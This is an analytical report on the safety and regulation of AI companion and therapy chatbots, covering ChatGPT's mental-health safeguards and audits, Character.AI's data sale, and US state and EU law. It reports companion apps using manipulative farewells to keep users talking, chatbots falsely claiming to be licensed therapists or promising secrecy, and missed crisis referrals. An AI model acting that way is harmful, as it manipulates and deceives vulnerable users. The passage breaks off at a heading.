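In a statement after it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI said that a small team reviews the conversations of users who plan to hurt other people and can ban their accounts. If the team finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm, it may tell the police. OpenAI was not reporting self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Most American courts have given therapists a duty to protect intended victims since the *Tarasoff* case, but OpenAI's wording lets the company decide whether to report a threat.

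OpenAI has been under pressure to go further. A lawsuit accuses it of loosening its rules on conversations about suicide before the deaths of young users, IFLScience reports. Chief executive Sam Altman has suggested that it may be "reasonable" to alert the authorities when a minor expresses suicidal intent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*.

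In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. It also began sending sensitive conversations to safer models and expanded access to crisis hotlines. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the underlying scores for compliance with OpenAI's rules rose from 77 to 91 per cent in the company's own tests on suicide, and from 27 to 92 per cent in those on psychosis.

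OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional alert for adults, launched in May 2026. The user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then decide whether to send the notification, which mentions self-harm but includes nothing from the chat. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour.

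The idea is close to Alaska's rule that a counsellor's safety plan must name someone the client trusts. OpenAI worked on the idea with the American Psychological Association, whose chief executive endorsed it.

The feature's main weakness is that users have to set up the contact in advance. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but hid them from her therapist, parents and best friend. Someone so determined to keep a secret might never nominate a contact. Staffing may be another problem. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

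A week after the launch, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addressed risks that become clear only over time. For example, a user might describe despair on Monday and ask an apparently harmless question about medicines on Thursday. ChatGPT can now draw on "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. The American Psychological Association's advice to limit chatbots' memory has a drawback here, because a chatbot that forgot Monday's conversation would miss the connection.

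OpenAI reports that these changes improved safe responses by 50 per cent in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. The gain across separate conversations was 39 per cent on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. These figures are hard to interpret without a starting point, because a 50 per cent improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20 to 30 per cent of cases or from 60 to 90. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes.

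An outside audit was less favourable. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of filters, settings and instructions that it applies to accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the charity Common Sense Media, assessed it in *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Its testers had already examined ChatGPT in July and early August, so they could compare the results by sending the same prompts from the same kinds of accounts after the launch. They used more than 4,000 prompts in all.

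After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought were warranted. The Institute expects at least 95 per cent success on five severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three. It refused explicit sexual roleplay, but some other protections were worse than before. The Institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, and its executive director, Tom Siegel, advised teenagers not to use it, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

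The testers also linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. None of these new accounts triggered an alert to parents, and alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. OpenAI could argue that it kept its promise to notify parents "in limited high-risk situations", but most parents would expect an alert the first time their child mentioned suicide.

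The Institute takes money from industry, including some companies whose products it evaluates, though its harsh verdict suggests that this did not make it lenient. The Institute and OpenAI tested different versions with different prompts and standards, so the Institute's result does not directly contradict OpenAI's 91 per cent. But a company that writes both the rule and the test can easily overlook what a parent would count as a failure.

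### Age limits

Character.AI has the stricter age rule. It long relied on users to give their own date of birth, and Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned that they could easily enter a false one. In October 2025 the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reports that it first limited them to two hours a day and introduced a new age-checking system. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) links the ban to lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

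OpenAI chose to admit teenagers and give them a different version. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, and said in January 2026 that it would automatically place users in the under-18 version if its software predicted that they were under 18. The software predicts a user's age from their stated age, how old the account is, when and how they use it, and what they talk about.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tried to trigger this system from accounts registered to adults. None of the accounts switched to the teenage version over many days of testing, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The system may do better with real teenagers, whose accounts may differ from the testers' in other ways, such as hours of use. But a counsellor whose client said they were 13 could not keep treating them as an adult.

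### Keeping users talking

In an October 2025 update, OpenAI treated emotional reliance on AI as a safety problem, alongside suicide and psychosis. ChatGPT may suggest a break after a long session. Under OpenAI's stricter rules for teenagers, the model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that the model still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it as a person.

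Companion apps have more reason to encourage attachment, because many earn money from subscriptions, extra features or advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. The language model GPT-4o played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges of small talk. The study collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative.

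PolyBuzz used manipulative tactics in 59 per cent of its replies, Talkie in 57 per cent, Replika in 31 per cent, Character.AI in 26.5 per cent and Chai in 13.5 per cent. The sixth app, Flourish, used none. The average was 37.4 per cent for the first five apps and about 31 per cent for all six. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading, demanding an answer and pretending to hold the user back.

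De Freitas and colleagues built their own companion, "Jessie", on GPT-4 to test whether these tactics work. In their experiment, 1,161 adults each chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
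| A hint that she has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| A plea not to leave, because she exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the polite one did. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, while anger led people to send extra messages, some of them complaints. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to go. Many were polite, and one reassured Jessie that she had been "more than enough".

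The effects are large but brief, since even the most effective reply kept people for only about a minute and a half. De Freitas and colleagues also examined three other sets of chatbot conversations and found that only 11.5 to 23.2 per cent contained a goodbye. If users of the five manipulative apps say goodbye about as often, they would get one of these replies in roughly 4 to 9 per cent of conversations. The figure would be higher for heavy users, who said goodbye in more than half of the longest conversations.

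The audit cannot show whether anyone at these companies planned the replies. A language model may have picked up clingy farewells from fiction, and users write many of the characters on Character.AI. That excuse is weaker for Replika, which offers each user a single companion and advertises it as "the AI companion who cares". Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can let people leave without pressing them to stay. It was the only one of the six apps with no paid extras at the time.

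Companies may have a commercial reason to stop using manipulative farewells. In a final experiment, they made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, especially when the wording was needy or coercive. The hint about one more thing may be harder to get rid of, because it kept people on the app longest and caused little open annoyance.

Stricter rules can also distress users who are already attached. When Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, some users described feelings similar to grief. Changing a product overnight after people have spent years forming a relationship with it creates a problem that therapists would recognise from the sudden end of treatment.

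### Claims to be a therapist, and promises of secrecy

Character.AI tells users that its characters are fictional, but its characters have told them otherwise. One called "Therapist" claimed to be a licensed clinical professional counsellor trained in cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people re-examine unhelpful thoughts. A small notice at the bottom of the page said that it was not a real person and that users should treat everything it said as fiction. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes this character, which had by then held more than 40 million conversations. The notice is accurate, but believing it means rejecting the reason many users had for choosing the character.

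Another character posing as a therapist told testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones (2026) recounts this in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, citing a filing by state attorneys general. No character could keep that promise, because the company stored the conversations.

Early in 2026, Character.AI settled several lawsuits over teenagers' self-harm and suicide, and on 12 October it filed for bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed the filing on "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It assured users that its privacy policy still protected their information and reminded them they could download their data or delete their accounts.

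The company then included the conversations in its sale. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, which they said involved chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. A judge made the company reveal that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind the first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the court also ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data.

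Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, up from its opening offer of $10 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. The new owner will run the platform, and adults' accounts and chat histories will transfer so that people can carry on where they left off. Accounts of users under 18 will not transfer. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026.

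Excluding minors meets one of the states' main concerns, but it depends on identifying them. A child who once entered a false date of birth could still be counted as an adult unless the newer age checks caught them. Adults have less protection. Before the auction, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) described terms under which users would not be asked again before their chats moved, and the contract's privacy promises would end when the sale closed. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that an earlier draft contract contained none of the nine conditions the states had proposed on the use of data. The new owner says it will maintain Character.AI's privacy standards, but this is another voluntary commitment unless the court makes it a condition of the sale.

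### A therapist's code applied to software

A company's rules cover the problems it has chosen to address. Iftikhar and colleagues instead examined how well language models would comply with the codes that bind human therapists, mainly the American Psychological Association's.

For 18 months, the researchers followed seven peer counsellors, who had a role equivalent to volunteers on a text-based support service and had trained in cognitive behavioural techniques. The counsellors wrote instructions for a model to behave like a therapist, tested it on themselves in 110 sessions, and met weekly to discuss what went wrong. Three licensed psychologists then assessed another 27 sessions that the researchers had simulated from published transcripts of real peer counselling.

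The study identified 15 kinds of violation, and careful instructions did not eliminate them. Some involved poor technique, such as lecturing, forgetting what the user had said and applying the same textbook exercise to quite different problems. Others could do direct harm. When one simulated client said that her father wished she had never been born, the model treated the belief as fact instead of helping her examine it. When another described being lonely and depressed, the model gave no crisis number. It said it was unable to help and suggested a professional or someone she trusted, a response one psychologist called abandonment.

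Some items on the list are less convincing than others. Iftikhar and colleagues count phrases such as "I understand" as deceptive empathy, because software has no feelings. But a therapist who never said such things would seem cold, and the psychologists also criticised models for being cold in a crisis. Telling users clearly that they are talking to software might remove much of the deception while keeping the warmth. The findings on crises and false beliefs are stronger, because a human therapist who did the same would also be at fault.

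The study does not report how often each violation occurred or compare the models with human counsellors. It tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and two of Claude 3, which were old by the time Brown University's *New study* (2025) announced the results. OpenAI's later scores suggest that newer models respond better to suicidal users, but the 2026 test of ChatGPT for Teens suggests that the improvement is incomplete and that a new safety mode can make some things worse. Neither set of results covers most of the 15 violations, so it is unclear whether newer models are better at, for instance, letting clients reach their own conclusions.

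Other researchers have turned professional codes into benchmarks, standard sets of test cases that anyone can run on a new model. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) scores a model's ethical reasoning from one to five on each of the five general principles in the American Psychological Association's ethics code, such as integrity and justice. These principles are aspirational, whereas Iftikhar and colleagues relied more on the code's enforceable standards.

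*When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) does something similar with Chinese rules, including a 2025 trial ethics code that covers remote services. Some duties in these texts belong to institutions and a chatbot cannot carry them out, so the researchers test whether it directs the user to the right service and correctly says whose authority its advice rests on. *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople* (2025) tests models on motivational interviewing, a way of helping people find their own reasons to change. It concludes that leading models lack an ethical understanding of the technique, which someone could misuse to persuade people of almost anything.

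OpenAI published its own benchmark, MentalHealthBench, in September 2026. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that more than 80 licensed experts helped develop it and that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies. The benchmark also covers ordinary troubles such as stress and difficult relationships, which probably account for far more conversations. OpenAI has an interest in designing a test that its models do well on, but the benchmark is open, so competitors and critics can run it too. This improves on the self-assessment that the International Coaching Federation allows for AI coaches. However, because the test is public, developers can train a model on the kinds of cases it contains without making the model safer in others.

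### Where scripted tests mislead

Short tests can miss problems that take time to develop. De Freitas and colleagues had only four exchanges with each companion before saying goodbye, while some users talk to theirs every day for months. OpenAI's work on safety summaries started from the same problem, because a message can look harmless until someone reads it alongside an earlier one. A chatbot might pass a test in which the user announces a plan to die but fail someone who reveals one gradually.

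The simulated users can be unrealistic as well. De Freitas and colleagues told GPT-4o to be casual and ask follow-up questions, which made the simulated user livelier than many lonely people would be. In the 27 sessions that psychologists assessed for Iftikhar and colleagues, the client's words came from a conversation with a human counsellor. The model replied at each point, but the client could not object or change the subject. The peer counsellors' 110 sessions avoided this problem, but the counsellors knew what good therapy looked like and could steer the model back when it went wrong, whereas an ordinary user may not notice the mistake.

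An account's history also affects the result, as the Youth AI Safety Institute found by testing ChatGPT with both new and old accounts. If it had used only new accounts, it would have concluded that ChatGPT never alerts parents. Results from old accounts alone might have suggested that the alerts work.

Results also go out of date quickly. The peer counsellors finished their work in October 2024, and OpenAI had replaced the models they used by the time the study was presented a year later. A company can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight without changing the chatbot's name. Therapists' habits change more slowly, so a good audit of therapists would stay useful for longer. Testers have to repeat the same test on a chatbot after each major update, as the Institute did in August.

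Agents are harder to test because they also act outside the conversation. For example, a transcript does not show whether a parent received an alert from ChatGPT, so the Institute's testers had to link a second account and wait. A missed alert may leave a teenager without help, and a false one may expose a secret to the wrong person. OpenAI has staff check each message to a trusted contact before it goes out. Iftikhar and colleagues and De Freitas and colleagues tested only chatbots' replies, so their findings offer little guidance on an agent that can e-mail a user's employer or cancel a therapy appointment.

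## Which AI companions and coaches does the law now cover?

Several American states now legally require some of what AI companies had only promised, such as referring suicidal users to a crisis line. Legislatures moved much faster than they had on online therapy. Ohio filed its rule on online counselling 12 years after the first voluntary standards. Utah's law on mental health chatbots was in force by May 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. In 2026, legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

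The new statutes are either companion laws, which cover chatbots that hold continuing conversations with users on any subject, or therapy laws, which cover chatbots that offer mental health care or claim to.

### How many laws are there?

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted companion laws in 12 states at the start of September 2026. Only those in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. At least eight states had therapy laws: Delaware, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Utah and Vermont. Rhode Island had both, so at least 19 states had one or the other.

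Other counts differ because they use different criteria. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by an app company, includes only laws whose text was available from an official source. That gives six therapy laws, excluding those of Delaware and Maine, and twelve companion laws in eleven states. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) leaves out Utah, which permits such chatbots, but includes Colorado, which the other two sources class as having a companion law. "Ban" is too strong a word for some of these laws. Tennessee's, for example, restricts only what a company may claim.

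### What the therapy laws prohibit

| State | Main rule | Penalty per violation | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | A mental health chatbot must disclose that it is AI; the company may not sell users' health information or target advertisements using what they type | Up to $2,500 | May 2025 |
| Nevada | A company may not present AI as a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor, or offer AI "specifically programmed" to provide professional mental health care | Up to $15,000 | July 2025 |
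| Illinois | Nobody may offer therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Up to $10,000 | August 2025 |
| Tennessee | A company may not advertise or represent AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 | July 2026 |

Illinois restricts who may provide therapy, as a full licensing law does, and Rhode Island and Vermont have followed its model. The Illinois law also bars licensed clinicians from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, and requires them to get written consent before using AI on recorded sessions.

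Utah regulates the product instead. Chatbots there must disclose that they are AI before use, when a user returns after seven days away, and whenever a user asks. The state's limits on data would bar a chatbot company from doing what the FTC accused BetterHelp of doing with its clients' answers. According to Moen, a company also gains a legal defence if it files its own safety policy with the state.

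### What the companion laws have in common

All 12 companion laws require a company to tell users that they are talking to AI. They also require a protocol for detecting users who express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves, and for referring them to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require a further response when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's must draw on "clinical best practices and expertise", whereas most of the laws leave the content of the protocol to the company. It is unclear how often a protocol can fail before the company is in breach. ChatGPT for Teens had a protocol but still missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that outside testers thought necessary.

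Ten of the 12 laws have stricter rules for minors. These rules generally require companies to take reasonable measures to block sexual content, stop chatbots from offering rewards for staying, and prevent emotional manipulation and dependency. Companies usually have these duties only if they know, or have reason to know, that the user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to estimate users' ages, though Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk of sexual content.

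Several of the laws also forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. Colorado's law extends this ban to other licensed occupations, including dietetics and law. In August 2026, the state's attorney general published proposed rules for applying it.

### California and New York go further

California passed its first law on AI companions, SB 243, in October 2025. It requires companies to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to AI, according to Briefly's *Gov. Newsom vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom sides with tech lobby in AI companion standoff* reports that late changes exempted video games and smart speakers, and that some industry groups came to support the bill as an alternative to a stricter one.

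The stricter bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering chatbots to anyone under 18 unless the company could ensure that its chatbots would not engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use, according to Newsday (2025). This worry is fair because no developer can guarantee everything a language model will write. Connecticut has since adopted a similar but slightly less strict rule, which bars companies from offering minors a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful exchanges.

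On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. Companies must also assess the risks to children and show what they did about them. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). No other AI or privacy bill in that session gave individuals the right to sue. California's audit is a considerably stronger check than ICF's, which lets AI coaching companies certify themselves.

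New York's first companion law had no special rules for minors. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bans a dozen kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that a chatbot may not use flattery, encourage secrecy, or suggest to a child that it has emotions or that the two have a real relationship. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that companies must check users' ages by several methods, at least one of which does not need government identification, and then delete the age data.

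The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general can sue a developer, and the penalties can include shutting the chatbot down and destroying data. These penalties are the closest any of these laws comes to a licensing board's power to end a practitioner's career.

Its vague terms may cause trouble. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a chatbot tells a 12-year-old that her essay's opening is excellent, that could be flattery or honest feedback. A cautious company might make its chatbot colder with children, which could both help and harm a lonely child, or exclude children altogether, as Character.AI did before it was required to.

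### Eight states against OpenAI

The largest state action so far does not depend on a chatbot law. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own state courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and misled consumers about the product's safety. They also say that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions and encourage people to harm themselves or others. The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). In response, OpenAI cited its parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users.

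The suits rely on consumer protection law, as the FTC did against BetterHelp. Five of the eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Kansas, Montana and West Virginia) are on neither of Tobey and colleagues' lists, and the other three states' companion laws have not taken effect. A state can therefore sue over a chatbot without having a chatbot law. But under consumer protection law, it has to prove that the company deceived people or treated them unfairly, which may take years. Under a companion law, it could be enough to show that the company had no crisis protocol.

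Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, and British Columbia followed in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023. The suit is still a credible threat, given that Meta has since agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

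No state appears to have announced a penalty under a therapy or companion law yet. Most of the companion laws have not taken effect, so the lack of penalties is weak evidence about whether states will enforce them.

### Could the federal government override the states?

Congress has not passed a law on companion chatbots. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws, but not those on child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the state laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. WilmerHale reports that in late September 2026 leading AI executives met Trump in Washington to endorse a federal approach that favoured self-regulation.

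If Congress passed a law like the order, it would probably leave rules for children in place but might override rules for adults. Therapy laws such as those of Illinois and Nevada protect everyone, so they seem more likely to be overridden than New York's new law.

### The European Union and Britain

The European Union's AI Act, which applies in every member state, has since August 2026 required companies to design AI systems so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. The Act also bans AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age or a disability, in ways that cause significant harm. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as their voice or face, except for medical or safety reasons. An AI coach that inferred a manager's stress from her tone of voice could break this rule, while one that only read her messages probably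 would not. The Act does not require crisis protocols like the American ones.

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the developer of Replika, €5 million in 2025 under existing European data protection law, partly because the company had no effective way of checking users' ages.

Britain has no law specifically for AI companions. Its Online Safety Act of 2023 was written mainly for search engines and for services where users see one another's content. It covers chatbots that users create and share, but a chatbot that only talks privately to one person can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap.

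### What falls outside these laws?

Adults have the least protection from the features that make companions hard to leave, because most American rules on emotional manipulation apply only to minors. Everyone in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment was an adult, so those rules would not stop a companion from begging them to stay. There is some reason for the distinction, since an adult may knowingly want an affectionate or flattering companion, and the state should be slower to decide what adults may hear. That reasoning is less convincing for an adult in a mental health crisis. The crisis protocols apply at any age, as does Washington's ban on chatbots expressly claiming to be human.

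Exceptions for business use leave another gap. Every companion law except Hawaii's exempts chatbots used for business purposes or for narrow functions. This sensibly spares a bank's customer service bot from asking about suicide. But if a company gives its managers an AI coach that asks every week about their workload, sleep and conflicts with colleagues, the vendor could argue that this is a business use too. Whether that argument succeeds will depend on how each state words its exception. Sponsors such as employers pay for most human coaching in ICF's survey, so if AI coaching develops the same way, the exception could affect much of the market.

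McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies have been trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

None of the main statutes regulates coaching as such, so an AI coach is covered only if it meets the definition of a companion or offers something the state treats as therapy. Most companion laws apply to chatbots with humanlike features that sustain a relationship over several conversations. A coach with a name and a memory of the user's goals may well qualify, but a tool that drills people for one job interview probably does not. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use a broader definition, which covers any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". From 2027, most AI coaches sold to individuals in those states will probably need a crisis protocol, whereas ICF, in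 its basic standard, asks only for a warning and directions to help.

The laws cover only part of what an AI agent does. An agent that talks to someone every evening could count as a companion, in which case it would have to disclose that it is AI and respond to suicidal messages. These duties don't address whether it may e-mail the user's employer, cancel a therapy appointment or tell a relative what the user said. Colorado can stop an agent from claiming to be a lawyer, but that would not help a user whose agent truthfully said it was software and then sent a damaging letter to their landlord.

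By September 2026, 31 states were on neither list. One was Ohio, where a counsellor needs a state licence to treat someone by video, but no companion or therapy law covers a chatbot that discusses the same problems with the same person. General consumer law still applies to the company that runs it.

### Why a ban on posing as a professional does little for coaching

A rule against posing as a licensed professional protects the value of a licence. Coaching has no licence, so an AI product can call itself a coach, or even a "master life coach" with 20 years' experience, without breaking the rule. The claim about experience might be deceptive under consumer law, and a false claim to an ICF credential certainly would be, but neither is a claim to hold a licence.

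What a therapy law covers depends heavily on its wording, as two state laws show. Tennessee forbids a company to represent that its AI "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional". Nevada bans a list of titles and any system "specifically programmed" to do work that would count as professional mental health care if a human did it. The answers below are based on this wording, not on court decisions.

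| What a company sells | Tennessee | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| "A licensed therapist on your phone" | Banned | Banned |
| "An AI counsellor for anxiety" | Probably banned | Banned, because "counselor" is a listed title |
| "An AI coach that treats your anxiety" | Unclear, because "coach" is not a professional title but "treats" suggests a professional's work | Probably banned, because of what the system is programmed to do |
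| "An AI coach for your next promotion" | Allowed | Allowed |
| A general chatbot that a user asks about panic attacks | Allowed if the company makes no such claim | Probably allowed, because the company did not program it specifically for this |

Tennessee's law is close to title protection, and a careful company could avoid it by changing a few words in how it describes its product. Nevada's is harder to avoid because it depends on what a system is for as well as what the company calls it. But both laws probably leave out general chatbots, which many people use for emotional support. The APA tried to avoid this problem in its health advisory by focusing on how people use a product, but an advisory imposes no penalties.

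Legislators could define therapy more broadly, but a broader definition risks covering wellness products too. SB 903, a 2026 California bill, defined psychotherapy services as those provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a mental health or substance use condition, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. The bill excluded religious counselling and peer support, but a chatbot would not qualify as peer support, which the bill defined as coming from people with lived experience. The word "improve" could arguably have covered both an AI coach that promised to relieve burnout and a meditation app.

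### The argument over banning AI therapy

SB 903 would have brought something like the Illinois ban to California, the most populous state. Its sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla, wanted to let AI support clinicians and do administrative work but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice*). The bill passed its final votes 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly (LegiScan, 2026, *CA SB903*).

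Supporters argued that people were relying on "AI therapists" with no clinical oversight. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) noted that conversations with companions that claimed to give therapeutic advice had sometimes led to "tragic outcomes". The chief executive of the California Behavioral Health Association warned that chatbots could give wrong information and mishandle crises. Research on ethical violations by language models and tests of ChatGPT for Teens support these concerns, especially the one about crises. A ban is also simpler to apply than a safety standard, because officials don't have to decide whether a chatbot's therapy is good.

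Some supporters were also concerned about their jobs. According to So (2026), in *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*, Padilla said the bill would keep AI from replacing licensed professionals, and a healthcare workers' union backed it. Protecting jobs is a legitimate interest, but it is separate from patient safety.

Opponents mainly argued about access to care. TechNet, an industry group, told the Associated Press, which So cites, that every county in California was short of behavioural health workers, and that the bill put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of tools for intake and screening. Senator Steve Padilla's side agreed about the shortage. His office's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* reports that nearly a third of Californians live where there are too few providers.

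Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he thought the bill's restrictions too broad and objected to requiring a professional's direct approval of routine screening results. On the same day he signed AB 1979, which stops AI from independently performing functions reserved for licence holders and brings health care chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality law. AB 1979 could cover some of what the vetoed bill covered, depending on how courts read "functions".

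### What the Therabot trial adds

The best evidence that a ban could deprive people of useful help comes from a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers built. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) reports on 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

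| Average fall in symptom score after four weeks | Therabot | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 6.13 points | 2.63 points |
| Anxiety | 2.32 points | 0.13 points |
| Eating disorder concerns | 9.83 points | 1.66 points |

Each row uses a different scale, so the rows cannot be compared. On the depression scale, which runs from 0 to 27, a difference of 3.5 points between the groups is substantial for four weeks. Participants used the chatbot for more than six hours on average.

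The trial doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, because it compared Therabot with a waiting list, and people who know they are getting nothing have little reason to feel better. But many Californians have no therapist, and for them a waiting list is the realistic alternative.

The trial also had human supervision that an ordinary app would lack. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over concerns about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct inappropriate messages from Therabot, such as medical advice. That is manageable with 106 users over four weeks, but at the same rate, an app with a million users would need more than 260,000 interventions in four weeks.

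Therabot's results also can't be assumed to hold for ChatGPT or a companion on Character.AI, because nobody built or tested them for this purpose. This makes a ban on AI therapy somewhat perverse in practice. Illinois would bar a company from offering Therabot as therapy without a licensed professional conducting it, however good the evidence, but a user there can still describe the same symptoms to a general chatbot that doesn't claim to treat them.

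A better law would probably let a company offer a therapy chatbot once it had trial evidence and a staffed system for emergencies, and would require general chatbots to meet the same emergency standard. Utah's law comes closer to this than Illinois's, but it requires disclosure and limits on data rather than proof that the product works. Illinois legislators could fairly reply that most products on sale in 2025 had no such proof and that they can relax the ban later, though the history of online therapy suggests they may be slow to do so.

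## When do voluntary codes hold, and does the AI companion market meet the conditions?

Much of the best evidence on voluntary codes comes from other industries, especially chemicals. American factories must report the toxic chemicals they release, so researchers can check whether companies that signed a code went on to behave better than companies that did not, which the audits of therapists' websites could not show.

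### A chemical code without penalties

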